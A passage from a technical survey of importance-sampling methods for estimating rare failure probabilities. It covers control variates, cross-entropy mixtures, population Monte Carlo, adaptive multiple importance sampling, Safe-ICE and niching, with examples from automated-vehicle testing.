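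Owen and Zhou's estimator from 2000 removes this loss. It is the control-variate estimator that also gives the best weighting functions for multiple importance sampling: it subtracts a weighted sum of the component densities and adds back the exact integral of that sum. With coefficients b₁, …, b_J, the estimate is

μ̂ = Σⱼ bⱼ + (1/n) Σ [I(xᵢ)p(xᵢ) − Σⱼ bⱼqⱼ(xᵢ)]/ψ(xᵢ).

Owen and Zhou proved a guarantee for this estimator. Let σₖ² be the variance of one run when component k is the only proposal. With the best coefficients,

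Var(μ̂) ≤ minₖ σₖ²/(nαₖ).

To prove this, choose any component k, set bₖ = μ and set the other coefficients to zero. The estimate becomes

μ̂ = μ + (1/n) Σ [I(xᵢ)p(xᵢ) − μqₖ(xᵢ)]/ψ(xᵢ).

The function in brackets integrates to zero, so the variance is

(1/n) ∫ (I(x)p(x) − μqₖ(x))²/ψ(x) dx.

The mixture density ψ is at least αₖqₖ, so this is at most

(1/(nαₖ)) ∫ (I(x)p(x) − μqₖ(x))²/qₖ(x) dx = σₖ²/(nαₖ).

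The tester cannot use these coefficients without knowing μ, but the best coefficients give a variance at least as low. Because k was arbitrary, the bound holds for every component, and fixing the number of samples from each component can only lower the variance further. *Efficient estimation of multiple expectations with the same sample by adaptive importance* (2022) studies the version that subtracts only one component density, which is enough for the proof if the tester knows which component is good.

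The combined estimate is at least as good as one that uses only the nαₖ runs from the best component, even if the tester doesn't know which component that is. If one component is the exact failure distribution, σₖ² is zero and so is the error of the combined estimate. The balance heuristic's guarantee relative to a single component has an extra term proportional to μ²/n, which control variates remove. He and Owen note that this term is often negligible for rare events, but it matters when the proposals are so good that the rest of the variance is equally small.

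The guarantee is less useful for a system with several modes, because no single component covers them all. In the running example, the better of the two components has a variance of 2,500 per run when used alone, so with 10,000 runs the bound allows a standard error of more than 300 times μ.

He and Owen's proof of the minimum-share result gives a more useful bound if qₖ is replaced with any mixture of the components. If that mixture has variance σ² per run and ψ is at least λ times its density everywhere, the variance with the best coefficients is at most σ²/(nλ). For example, adding a 10% nominal share to any mixture gives λ = 0.9, so with control variates the defensive component increases the variance by at most about 11%.

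### When the regression is unstable

The tester can estimate the coefficients by linear regression. For each run, safe or failed, let

Yᵢ = I(xᵢ)p(xᵢ)/ψ(xᵢ) and Zᵢⱼ = qⱼ(xᵢ)/ψ(xᵢ) − 1.

Each Z has mean zero under the mixture. The tester regresses Y on the Z values, and the intercept is the estimate of μ.

The ordinary regression fails if it includes all J components, because the shares make Σⱼ αⱼZᵢⱼ equal to zero on every run, so each Z is an exact combination of the others. Hua, Grittmann and Slusallek (2023), in *Revisiting controlled mixture sampling for rendering applications*, explain why this leaves infinitely many solutions. If the tester adds sαⱼ to every coefficient bⱼ, for any number s, the estimate gains s from the first sum and loses s from the second. All the solutions therefore give the same estimate, and the tester can choose one by dropping a component from the regression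 or by requiring the coefficients to sum to μ. The tester can also solve the regression with a singular value decomposition, which tolerates this redundancy.

Nearly redundant components cause more trouble. If two components almost coincide, their Z values are almost equal, and the regression may give them huge coefficients of opposite sign that vary greatly between samples.

A component's coefficient is unreliable when the component receives very few runs. For example, if a component with no overlap receives ten of 10,000 runs, its Z value is 999 on those ten runs and −1 on all the others, so its coefficient depends almost entirely on ten results. He and Owen's minimum shares help to prevent this. A regression with almost as many components as failures is also unreliable, because it can fit the noise in a few large weights. The usual argument that estimating the coefficients adds almost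 no error assumes that the number of runs grows while the number of components stays fixed.

He and Owen also proposed a version that subtracts multiples of qⱼ − p instead of qⱼ. Each of these differences integrates to zero, so there is nothing to add back. The nominal component's difference is zero everywhere and drops out, which removes the exact redundancy. The second moment in this version is

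∫ [I(x)p(x) − Σⱼ bⱼ(qⱼ(x) − p(x))]² / Σⱼ αⱼqⱼ(x) dx.

The integrand has the form y²/z, where y is a linear function of the coefficients plus a constant, and z is positive and linear in the shares. This function is jointly convex in y and z, so the tester can optimise the shares and coefficients together.

In the test with 109 components, doing both improved the variance reduction only from 1,664 to 1,677 and raised the running time from 9.6 to 23.3 seconds. Almost all of the improvement over equal shares came from the mixture weights.

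## Fitting the mixture during testing

The mixtures so far had components at 3 and −3.5 because the tester already knew where the failures were. Usually the tester has to learn the centres, widths and shares of the components from the simulations. In adaptive importance sampling, the tester does this in rounds, drawing runs from the current mixture and using the results to fit the next one.

### The cross-entropy method with a Gaussian mixture

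The cross-entropy method maximises a weighted sum of log q(x) over the failures found so far, and this sum is empty if the first round produces no failures. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe the standard remedy, which begins with an easier event and tightens it:

1. Draw n disturbances from the current proposal, starting with the nominal distribution, and simulate them.
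2. Sort the runs by severity score and keep the worst 1% to 10%, called the elite. The threshold c is the highest score among them. If c is already below zero, set it to zero and keep every failure.
3. Fit a new proposal to the elite, giving each run its importance weight wᵢ.
4. Repeat until c reaches zero, then draw a new sample from the last proposal and estimate μ from that sample alone.

For a single Gaussian, step 3 has a direct solution, the weighted mean and covariance of the elite. For a mixture it does not, because nobody knows which component should account for which run. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between two calculations. First it divides each elite run among the components in proportion to their densities there:

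rᵢₖ = αₖqₖ(xᵢ) / Σⱼ αⱼqⱼ(xᵢ).

It then refits each component to its portion of the elite:

αₖ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

mₖ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖxᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖ,

Cₖ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖ(xᵢ − mₖ)(xᵢ − mₖ)ᵀ / Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖ.

Here αₖ is the component's share, mₖ its mean and Cₖ its covariance. Repeating the two calculations never lowers the weighted sum of log q(x), but it can converge to a local maximum that depends on the starting values.

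In the running example, a natural score is the smaller of 3 − x and x + 3.5. With 1,000 runs per round, an elite of 10% and two components, the average course of the method is as follows:

| Round | Runs drawn from | Threshold c | Elite on the right | Elite on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nominal distribution | 1.55 | 74 | 26 |
| 2 | 74% centred at 1.89, 26% at −2.33 | 0.64 | 85 | 15 |
| 3 | 81% centred at 2.70, 19% at −3.15 | 0 | 133 | 20 |

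In the third round more than 10% of the runs fail, so the method keeps all 153 failures. The final fit has components at 3.28 and −3.75 with shares of 85% and 15%, which are the true means and shares of the two modes.

Despite this close match, the fitted mixture is not the best proposal. Its standard deviations are only 0.27 and 0.24, which again makes the variance of the estimate infinite. Adding a 10% nominal component makes the variance finite and gives a relative standard error of 2.8% with 10,000 runs. Using components of standard deviation 1 centred at the two boundaries, with the same 10% nominal component, gives 2.0%.

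### Early use on automated vehicles

Two studies applied the cross-entropy method to vehicle testing before the current mixture methods. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, tested a controller that brakes when another car cuts in. They modelled the other drivers from 403,581 recorded lane changes. A single standard distribution fitted to such data mostly reflects ordinary driving and can fit very poorly in the tail, where crashes occur, so they divided each variable's range into intervals and fitted a separate distribution to each. The cross-entropy method then chose how to tilt each piece and how often to sample it. They report that this sped up the evaluation by almost four orders of magnitude.

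The components of such a mixture do not overlap, so only one component covers each interval. If no elite run falls in an interval, the cross-entropy fit gives its component a share of zero. The proposal then cannot produce a disturbance there, which violates the coverage condition. The tester can prevent this by setting a minimum share for each component.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a complete driving system, including its neural networks, in simulated highway traffic (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, 2018). The disturbances included the starting positions of the other cars and the parameters of neural networks that imitated human drivers. They used a single proposal from an exponential family, not a mixture, and produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain Monte Carlo. From the proposals of all rounds, they kept the one whose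 worst runs had the lowest scores. This rule selects for severity, so it can favour a proposal that concentrates on one kind of crash.

### How the smaller mode disappears

The table of rounds shows averages. In an actual test the elite is a random sample, and the smaller mode survives only if the elite includes some of its runs. In the running example, about 26% of the first elite lies on the left, so an elite of 100 will almost certainly include runs from that side. With 100 runs per round, the elite has only ten members, and there is a 5% chance that none of them is on the left.

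The risk also depends on how the score scales each requirement. Suppose an engineer measures the left requirement in units half the size, so that the score becomes the smaller of 3 − x and 2(x + 3.5). The same runs fail, but runs on the left now look safer than before, so they make up only 4% of the first elite.

| Runs in the first round | Elite | Chance of no left-hand elite run, original score | Same chance, rescaled score |
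|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10⁻¹³ | 1.7% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.25% | 44% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 67% |

When the elite set has no samples from the left, EM fits both components to the right-hand samples. Both end up centred near 1.9 with standard deviations of about 0.4 or less, so a draw would have to land some ten standard deviations from their centres to reach the left-hand elite region. The method then converges smoothly on the right mode alone. Having two components does not prevent this, and recovering the left mode takes a method that deliberately searches outside the region the proposal samples.

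EM can also badly fit a mode that has only a few elite runs. If only one elite run is on the left, EM can centre a component on it and shrink the width to zero, because the log density at that point grows without limit as the width shrinks. With 20 disturbances, a full covariance matrix contains 210 separate numbers, and any component fitted to fewer than 21 runs has zero width in at least one direction.

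### Population Monte Carlo

Population Monte Carlo adapts a set of simple proposals individually instead of fitting the components of a mixture jointly. In the original version, each of N proposals produces one draw, which receives its own-proposal weight. The algorithm then resamples: it picks N of these draws at random, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and centres the next N proposals on them. High-weight draws can be picked several times and low-weight draws are often dropped, so the proposals tend to gather where the weights are high.

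With own-proposal weights, resampling tends to remove the proposals on a small mode. Suppose 20 proposals are split evenly between the two modes of the running example. A proposal on the right typically contributes an average weight of 0.00135 and one on the left 0.00023, so resampling multiplies the ratio of left to right proposals by 0.17. The expected number on the left falls from ten to 2.9 after one round and to 0.6 after two.

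Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Population Monte Carlo*, replaced these weights with deterministic-mixture weights. If a mode has few proposals, the average density ψ is low there and each of its failures gets a larger weight, which makes up for there being few of them. In the running example, the left mode receives 14.7% of the resampled centres on average, however many proposals it had before, as long as at least one produced a failure. This average no longer shrinks towards zero, but resampling can still lose the mode by chance. With 20 proposals, the probability that resampling picks no centre on the left is 4% in each round, or about one in three over ten rounds. With 50 proposals, it is 0.03% per round.

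Elvira and colleagues also suggested resampling locally. The algorithm draws several samples from each proposal and picks exactly one of them as that proposal's next centre. This keeps every proposal, but it also prevents resampling from moving proposals from a mode that has too many to one that has too few.

Miller, Corcoran and Schneider (2021), in *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo*, dropped resampling altogether. They update each proposal by the cross-entropy method, using only its own draws but weighting them by the density of the whole mixture. For proposal j the update maximises

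Σᵢ I(g(xⱼᵢ) ≤ c) [p(xⱼᵢ)/ψ(xⱼᵢ)] log qⱼ(xⱼᵢ).

The shares are not fitted, because every proposal keeps the same number of draws. Miller and colleagues derive the update from the forward KL divergence of the whole mixture, but one step replaces the log density of the mixture with the log density of the proposal that generated the draw. The two differ when proposals overlap, so the update is a heuristic that does not minimise the divergence exactly.

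They compared it with local resampling and with global resampling, which picks the new centres from the draws of all the proposals together. Each test used 25 proposals, 100 draws per proposal and 20 rounds, and they repeated it 1,000 times. The table gives the root-mean-square error relative to μ:

| System | Failure probability | Local resampling | Global resampling | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
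| Arch with two modes | 3.01 × 10⁻³ | 4.2% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Second test | 8.67 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Series system with four modes | 2.22 × 10⁻³ | 5.4% | 66% | 2.3% |

Global resampling did far worse on the system with the most modes, as one would expect if it sometimes lost some of them. Miller and colleagues do not report which modes remained, however. Plain Monte Carlo with the same 50,000 runs would have had an error of 9.5% on that system.

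Each of their estimates used only the 2,500 runs of the last round. If all 50,000 runs had come from the final proposals, the error of 2.3% would have been about 0.5%. Using the earlier runs as well might therefore reduce the error.

### Reusing every earlier run

Adaptive multiple importance sampling (AMIS) does this by treating the proposals of all the rounds as one large mixture. Cornuet, Marin and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, recalculate every weight after every round. After t rounds with n₁, …, nₜ runs and proposals q₁, …, qₜ, each run drawn so far has the weight

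w(x) = p(x) / Σₛ (nₛ/Ωₜ) qₛ(x), where Ωₜ = n₁ + … + nₜ.

The algorithm then fits the next proposal to all the weighted runs. If an early proposal was poor, some of its runs may have very large weights, which would make a simple pooling of the rounds unreliable. In AMIS, such a weight shrinks as soon as a later proposal covers the same region.

Cornuet and colleagues tested this on a banana-shaped distribution, with a first round of 100,000 draws and ten more rounds of 10,000 each. The comparison method fitted Gaussian mixtures to past draws in the same way but kept the ordinary weights. In five dimensions, AMIS cut the mean squared error of the estimated variance of the first coordinate from 15.4 to 6.8. In 20 dimensions, it cut the error only from 94 to 67. These figures come from ten repetitions. The distribution has a single mode, so the test does not show how well AMIS keeps several modes.

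#### Why recycling causes bias

With fixed proposals, deterministic-mixture weights give unbiased estimates. In AMIS, later proposals depend on earlier runs, so a run influences the densities later used in its own weight. A two-run example shows the effect. Suppose a disturbance has two values, and only the first, which has nominal probability μ, causes a failure. The tester gives the failing value a 50% chance in the first run. If that run fails, the tester raises the chance to 90% for the second run; otherwise it stays at 50%.

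| First run | Average chance of the failing value | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 | (μ/2)(1 + 0.9)/0.7 = 1.357μ |
| Safe | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 | (μ/2)(0 + 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5μ |

Both cases are equally likely, so the estimate averages 0.929μ, which is 7% too low. This happens because the first run's weight goes down exactly when that run is a failure. If each run keeps the weight it had when the tester drew it, the estimates in the two rows become 1.5μ and 0.5μ, and their average is μ.

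The bias should shrink as the proposals settle, but Cornuet and colleagues could not prove this for AMIS as it is used in practice. They proved only that the estimate converges if the number of rounds and the earlier sample sizes stay fixed while the last sample grows without limit. In that case the recycled runs no longer matter. They also point out that the tester could remove the bias by running two separate streams of simulations, fitting the proposals to one and computing the estimate from the other.

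#### A version with a proof

Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2012), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, changed the algorithm so that they could prove convergence. Their version fits each new proposal only to the latest round, with ordinary weights, and recalculates the weights of all the runs once, at the end. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value with probability one as the number of rounds grows. One condition is that the round sizes nₜ grow fast enough for the sum of 1/nₜ to be finite, as with 100, 400, 900 and so on.

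In a population genetics problem with two unknowns, the modified version was more accurate than both the original and a simple pooling of the rounds. Marin and colleagues suggest that in the original, errors in the fitted proposals accumulate from one fit to the next. Round sizes in the experiment rose from 100 to 4,500 in steps of 100. If the rounds kept growing this way, the sum of 1/nₜ would be infinite, so the result supports the method but does not illustrate the theorem.

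The theorem has two other conditions that matter for failure probabilities. First, the proposal's best parameters must be averages of known functions, such as a mean and a covariance. The parameters that EM fits to a mixture do not have this form. Second, the variance must be finite for every proposal the algorithm could choose. Gaussians with freely fitted widths break this condition in the running example, but the Student's t proposals that Cornuet and colleagues recommend have heavier tails and avoid the problem.

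Consistency also gives little protection against missing a mode. Marin and colleagues warn that if the first sample misses a mode, there is "almost no chance" of seeing it later. Cornuet and colleagues call such algorithms "what-you-get-is-what-you-see" and advise devoting a large part of the computing effort to the first round. *Enhanced convergence rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with recycling schemes* (2025) replaces the random draws in the modified version with quasi-Monte Carlo points, which fill the space more evenly, to speed up convergence. Evenly spread points help most with smooth functions, but I(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region.

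Recycling also requires more density evaluations, because each run's weight depends on the density of every proposal from every round. With 20 rounds of 1,000 runs and 20 components per round, full recycling requires eight million component density evaluations, compared with 400,000 if each run uses only the mixture from its own round. As with other deterministic-mixture weights, the extra computation matters mainly when the simulator is fast.

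### Freezing the proposal

The simplest way to avoid the bias is step 4 of the cross-entropy method. The tester stops adapting, freezes the proposal and draws a new sample for the estimate. Let D stand for all the runs used in fitting and q_D for the resulting proposal. Once D is known, q_D is a fixed distribution, and if it satisfies the coverage condition then

E[μ̂ | D] = μ.

This holds for every D, so the average over all possible fitting runs is also μ. The fit doesn't cause bias, however good or bad it is, but it can still cause a large variance or leave out a mode.

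The last round of an adaptive method counts as a new sample if the tester fixed the number of rounds in advance, as Miller and colleagues did, but not if the tester also used the runs in that round to decide when to stop. If a method stops at the first round in which enough runs fail, a round with unusually many failures is more likely to be the last, so the last round's estimate tends to be too high.

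A tester can also use the earlier rounds without bias. Each run keeps the weight computed in its own round, with that round's full mixture as the denominator, and the tester averages the rounds' estimates with coefficients chosen beforehand. Given the earlier rounds, each round's estimate has expected value μ, so the errors of different rounds are uncorrelated even though later proposals depend on earlier runs. The variance is larger than AMIS can achieve, because a good later proposal cannot correct the bad weights of an early round.

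### Dividing the runs between fitting and estimating

Every run spent on fitting improves the proposal but leaves fewer runs for the final estimate. Suppose that after m fitting runs the relative variance of one final run is V + b/m, where V belongs to the best possible fit and b measures how costly errors in the fit are. With n runs in total, the relative variance of the estimate is

(V + b/m)/(n − m),

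which is smallest at

m = (√(b² + bVn) − b)/V.

For large n, this grows only as the square root of n. With b = 1,000 and V = 3.5, roughly the value for a well-placed mixture in the running example, the tester should use 14% of 10,000 runs for fitting, 5% of 100,000 and 1.7% of a million. Kroese and colleagues suggest a similar split, with perhaps 1,000 runs in each fitting round and 100,000 for the estimate.

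The formula assumes that the fit is already roughly right. One of their examples shows the effect of a poor fit. They estimated the probability of at least 48 heads in 80 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, which is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. After five fitting rounds of 10,000 runs, a typical estimate from 50,000 new runs was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with a reported relative error of 30%. They then fitted the same kind of proposal to 10,000 draws from a random walk confined to the rare event, and the estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸, with a reported relative error of 1%. Both estimates used the same number of final runs, so the difference came entirely from the quality of the fit.

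With several modes, the fit may lose a mode altogether. The term b/m accounts only for small errors in the centres and widths, so this risk is another reason to devote more effort to fitting.

### Too many components, and how Safe-ICE removes them

If a mixture has too few components, some of them end up covering several modes, or some modes are left out. With too many, each component is fitted to few runs, so its width becomes unreliable. Cornuet and colleagues chose the number of components once, by applying a statistical criterion to a large first round. Safe-ICE, the 2025 method by Gao and Karniadakis, starts with 20 components and removes some as it goes.

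Safe-ICE builds on the improved cross-entropy method (ICE), which uses every run in the fit instead of selecting an elite with a hard threshold. ICE multiplies each run's weight by Φ(−g(x)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and g is the severity score. This factor is close to 1 for severe failures, one half at the edge of the failure region and close to 0 for very safe runs. As σ falls towards 0, the factor approaches the failure indicator I(x). ICE chooses each new σ so that the weights vary by a set amount, which prevents the target from moving too far in one round.

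To remove components, Safe-ICE changes the EM update of the shares to

αₖ(new) = αₖ(EM) + β αₖ (log αₖ − Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ).

The term in brackets is negative for components with small shares and positive for those with large ones, so the large ones grow at the expense of the small. The algorithm deletes any component whose share falls to zero or below. This clears away duplicates, but the rule cannot tell a useless component from a useful one that covers a small mode. Take shares of 85.3% and 14.7%, the true shares in the running example, with β = 1, the value to which Gao and Karniadakis reset it at the start of each round's fit. The new share of the left component is

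0.147 + 0.147 × (−1.917 + 0.417) ≈ −0.07,

and the algorithm deletes it in one step. Left-hand runs would still count in the fit, so the remaining component would have to stretch over both modes.

Each Safe-ICE component describes a direction from the origin and a distance along it. The other change is to pair the usual light-tailed distribution of distances with a heavy-tailed one. The method starts with only the heavy-tailed distribution and phases it out as σ falls, so almost none of it remains in the last round. Early runs therefore reach distant failures sooner. However, both versions of a component point in the same direction, so the heavy tail extends the search outwards but not into new directions. Because the heavy tail has almost gone by the end, it does not bound the final weights as a permanent defensive component would.

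Gao and Karniadakis ran each method 50 times with 1,000 runs per round. The table shows results for the hardest setting of two tests. The error is for the average of the 50 estimates, and the spread is their standard deviation divided by their average.

| Test | Method | Error of the average | Spread | Refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four modes | Safe-ICE | 1.5% | 9% | 3.3 |
| | ICE, 2 components | 3.7% | 12% | 7.5 |
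| | ICE, 4 components | 58% | 100% | 11.7 |
| Three modes | Safe-ICE | 8.4% | 15% | 2.2 |
| | ICE, 3 components | 24% | 7% | 3.7 |
| | ICE, 6 components | 31% | 32% | 5.0 |

In the first test, two of the four modes account for most of the failure probability, and ICE did much better with two components than with four. In the second, ICE with three components gave 50 estimates that agreed closely with each other but were 24% off on average. Gao and Karniadakis attribute the error to a third mode that the light-tailed proposals missed. Safe-ICE had twice the spread but about a third of the error, so a tester who compared only the spread would have chosen the less accurate method.

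Safe-ICE was also tested on a heat-conduction model with ten random inputs and a failure probability of 4.69 × 10⁻⁷, and its average estimate was within 0.6% of the reference value. Gao and Karniadakis say the heavy tail brings little benefit in high dimensions, where nearly all the probability lies at about the same distance from the origin. None of their tests involved a control policy.

### Subset adaptive importance sampling

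Helal and Elvira try to prevent one mode from dominating the elite samples. Their method, subset adaptive importance sampling, keeps N proposals and makes K draws from each in every round. It selects about the best-scoring 10% of the eligible draws from each proposal separately, then pools them to set the next threshold. A proposal in a mode where scores fall slowly therefore still affects the threshold.

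Before refitting, the algorithm assigns each draw to the proposal with the highest density at that point, which may not be the one that produced it. It then updates every proposal by the cross-entropy method with deterministic-mixture weights. To keep the widths from collapsing, it blends each new covariance with the old one and widens the result slightly in all directions. If a few draws dominate the weights, it raises the weights to a power below 1 to even them out.

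The final estimate can recycle all the rounds by averaging their separate estimates, with each round counting for a fixed fraction of the next. It does not recalculate old weights, so it avoids the feedback that biases AMIS. However, the method stops when the threshold reaches zero, so the results of its own runs still determine which round is last. Recycling made little difference in the tests. On a system with four modes, it lowered the error with four proposals from 4.5% to 4.4%.

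That system has a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, and only two of its four modes contain a most likely failure point. Helal and Elvira repeated each test 100 times. With 200 draws per proposal in each round, the relative root-mean-square errors were:

| Proposals | Subset adaptive importance sampling | Cross-entropy population Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 302% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 453% |
| 6 | 3.5% | 180% |

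With two proposals, the new method settled on the two most likely failure points. With four, it found all four modes, while the older method found only two. Miller and colleagues reported an error of 2.3% for that older method on a similar system, but they used 25 proposals and the failures were about 35 times as common. An older subset method with a single proposal had an error of 21%, which was lower than the new method's error with two proposals, and it used half as many runs per round. Helal and Elvira's statement that their method performs best at every setting is therefore too strong.

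Their third test spread the runs over too many proposals. The failure region consists of many scattered pieces with a total probability of 7.3%. With 30 proposals and 50 draws from each, subset adaptive importance sampling had an error of 16%, and cross-entropy population Monte Carlo had 7.8%. Plain Monte Carlo with 1,500 runs, the number in a single round, would have had an error of 9%. With 200 draws per proposal, the new method's error fell to 3.5%, but this took about five rounds of 6,000 runs, and plain Monte Carlo with 30,000 runs would have had an error of 2%.

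## Finding failure modes that no proposal covers

Importance weights correct for how often a proposal produces a failure, but only after a run has reached that failure, so they cannot help locate a mode that no run has reached. Finding such a mode takes a separate search, and every search relies on some assumption about how the system behaves where it has not been tested.

The search can be much cruder than the estimate. Its runs do not have to come from a known density, because the tester uses them only to decide where to put components, then draws a new sample from the fixed mixture for the estimate. It is also better for a search to report too many modes than too few. A component with a 10% share of the runs, placed where nothing fails, raises the number of runs needed by only about 11%, whereas leaving out a needed component can make the estimate miss a whole mode.

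Four approaches to the search differ mainly in what they assume:

| Approach | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Niching | The severity score falls towards every important mode, and a safe midpoint reveals that two modes are separate |
| Repelling mixture components | Broad random draws land near every mode, and there are enough components to cover them all |
| Surrogate models | Scores at tested points predict the scores nearby |
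| Optimisation | The failure boundary has a formula that a solver can handle exactly |

### Niching importance sampling

Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions through selection and random change, and the whole population can end up at one solution. Niching techniques keep it spread over several. Kinnear and DiazDelaO adapt one of these techniques, the hill-valley test, to the search for failures. To compare two disturbances x and y, the algorithm simulates the point halfway between them. If the midpoint is safer than both,

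g((x + y)/2) > max{g(x), g(y)},

the test puts x and y in separate niches. In the running example, take failures at 3.2 and −3.6, with scores of −0.2 and −0.1. Their midpoint is −0.2, where the score is 3.2, so the test separates them. Failures at 3.1 and 3.4 have a midpoint that also fails, and the test keeps them together.

The test has no settings to tune and needs only one simulation per comparison, but checking a single midpoint can give the wrong answer. Two failures on opposite sides of a ring-shaped failure region have a safe midpoint, so the test splits one mode into two. This only adds some redundant components. Merging separate modes is worse. Suppose a system has two standard normal disturbances and fails in three small discs of equal size, centred at (4, −2), (4, 0) and (4, 2). The midpoint between the outer discs lies in the middle one, so the test can treat the outer two as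 one mode. Each outer disc accounts for about 11% of the failure probability.

The search is a series of chain runs, each of which starts at a random disturbance and takes a random walk of ten positions. The algorithm picks the position with the lowest score, makes that score the new threshold, and starts another walk there, during which the score may not rise above the threshold. A chain run ends when it reaches a failure, when the threshold has not moved for 20 walks, or after 100 walks. The algorithm records the end point even if it is safe, and then rejects any start or step that the hill-valley test assigns to the niche of a recorded point. Later chain runs therefore have to explore new niches and do not get stuck twice at the same near miss. If a random start falls in an explored niche, the algorithm tries again with gradually more noise, up to a standard deviation of 4. The search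 stops when these attempts run out or when the number of failures found passes a cap, which was ten in the experiments.

The algorithm starts a longer random walk inside the failure region from each failure found and fits one mixture component to each walk. The lengths of the walks don't reflect the modes' probabilities. In the running example, two equally long walks would put half of the positions in each mode, although the right-hand mode has 85% of the failure probability. The algorithm corrects the shares by weighting every position by its nominal density divided by the density of the fitted mixture. If both components fit perfectly, the weights are 2 × 0.00135 in the right-hand mode and 2 × 0.00023 in the left-hand mode, which gives the correct shares of 85% and 15%.

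The algorithm then draws batches of 250 runs from the mixture. If the weights vary too much, it extends the walks and refits. Otherwise it adds batches until the estimated relative standard error is 10% or less.

### Two functions that mislead sequential methods

Kinnear and DiazDelaO chose test functions on which following a falling score leads away from the most important mode. The piecewise-linear function is Breitung's two-mode system, where subset simulation usually ended up in a mode with less than 1% of the failure probability. Some starting points on this function do lead to the more likely mode, so a method that keeps them finds it.

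The "meatball" function is harder. Its score is

g(x) = 30/(A² + 1) + 20/(B² + 1) − 5,

where A = 4(x₁ + 2)²/9 + x₂²/25 and B = (x₁ − 2.5)²/4 + (x₂ − 0.5)²/25. The two fractions are hills of safety on either side of the origin. The most likely failure is near (−4.3, 0), and the mode around it accounts for nearly all of the failure probability. The score is about 8 at the origin and rises to about 26 at (−2, 0) before it falls to zero at that failure. A search that follows the falling score goes up or down between the hills instead, and reaches failures more than five standard deviations from the origin.

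Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran three methods 100 times each. Sequential importance sampling moves a population of random walks through gradually sharper versions of the failure distribution. The improved cross-entropy method (ICE) also uses gradually sharper versions, but refits a mixture to them. The table gives each method's average estimate as a percentage of the reference value and, in brackets, the spread of the estimates relative to their average.

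| System | Disturbances | Sequential importance sampling | ICE | Niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear | 2 | 131% (280%) | 92% (35%) | 96% (7%) |
| | 300 | 89% (273%) | 0.9% (109%) | 97% (11%) |
| Meatball | 2 | 72% (522%) | 98% (14%) | 97% (8%) |
| | 300 | 101% (350%) | 31% (993%) | 98% (9%) |
| Two masses on springs | 2 | 87% (262%) | 75% (42%) | 96% (8%) |
| | 100 | 85% (310%) | 32% (6%) | 89% (12%) |
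| Vehicle suspension | 3 | 0% | 100% (25%) | 108% (4%) |
| | 300 | 1% (652%) | 0.004% (991%) | 101% (12%) |

Niching is the only method that works in every row of the table. ICE's result on the springs with 100 disturbances is the most misleading. That system has two separate failure regions, one about three times as probable as the other. ICE's estimates agreed with one another to within 6% but averaged a third of the true value, which is roughly what a method would produce if it found only the less probable region every time.

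The niching estimates are slightly too low on the piecewise-linear function, where the exact answer is 3.20 × 10⁻⁵. They average between 3.05 and 3.07 × 10⁻⁵ in 2, 100 and 300 dimensions. These averages are about 4% too low, while chance would explain an error of only about 1% with 100 repetitions. The stopping rule is a likely cause. A sample with no large weights gives a low estimate and a low estimated error, so the method tends to stop on such samples, as Choi and Glynn warned.

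Niching needed 1,440 runs on the piecewise-linear function with two disturbances, compared with 12,500 for sequential importance sampling and 20,900 for ICE. With 300 disturbances it needed 24,400, because its walks get longer as the number of disturbances grows. On a financial problem with 102 disturbances and only one important mode, niching used 14,300 runs, while the other two methods used about 8,000. Kinnear and DiazDelaO accept the extra runs as necessary when the number of modes is not known in advance.

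They also warn that niching is "almost guaranteed" to underestimate the failure probability if the system has more important modes than the cap allows. A controller that makes four two-way choices in a run could have 16 modes, which is more than ten. The algorithm estimates an effective number of niches from the shares and overlap of the components, and a value close to the cap is a sign that the tester should raise it and start again.

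### FAMIS and components that repel each other

Niching finds the modes first and then fits a mixture. Helal and Elvira's FAMIS method does both at once, training a mixture whose components repel each other.

The components are not Gaussians in the space of disturbances, because failure regions are often curved. FAMIS uses a normalising flow, an invertible neural network f that turns a simple random variable z into a disturbance x = f(z). Each component starts as a Gaussian q₀ₖ over z, and its density over x is

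qₖ(x) = q₀ₖ(f⁻¹(x)) |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f⁻¹. The determinant accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space at that point. All the components share one network. The network learns the bends that the modes have in common, and each Gaussian has its own position and width. Adding components requires no extra simulations per round.

A new mixture would produce few failures, so FAMIS starts with an easier target. It replaces the failure indicator with the smooth function

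s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(κ(g(x) − u))),

lowers the threshold u from 5 to 0 during training, and makes the step steeper by raising κ. It also tempers the target, which means raising p(x)s(x) to the power 1/γ, with γ falling from 20 towards 1. Tempering flattens differences in probability. In the running example, the nominal density at −3.5 is only 20% of the density at 3, but after tempering with γ = 20 the ratio is 92%. The left mode is then almost as attractive to the mixture as the right one.

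In every round, FAMIS draws some runs from a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make extreme values common. At a scale of 1, 9% of its draws fall below −3.5, compared with 0.02% for the nominal distribution. The share of these exploratory runs starts at 30–50% and falls to 5–15%. This exploration is less useful with many disturbances, because FAMIS draws each one from its own Cauchy distribution. When only one of 20 disturbances matters, the other 19 all stay between −3 and 3 in only about 1% of draws.

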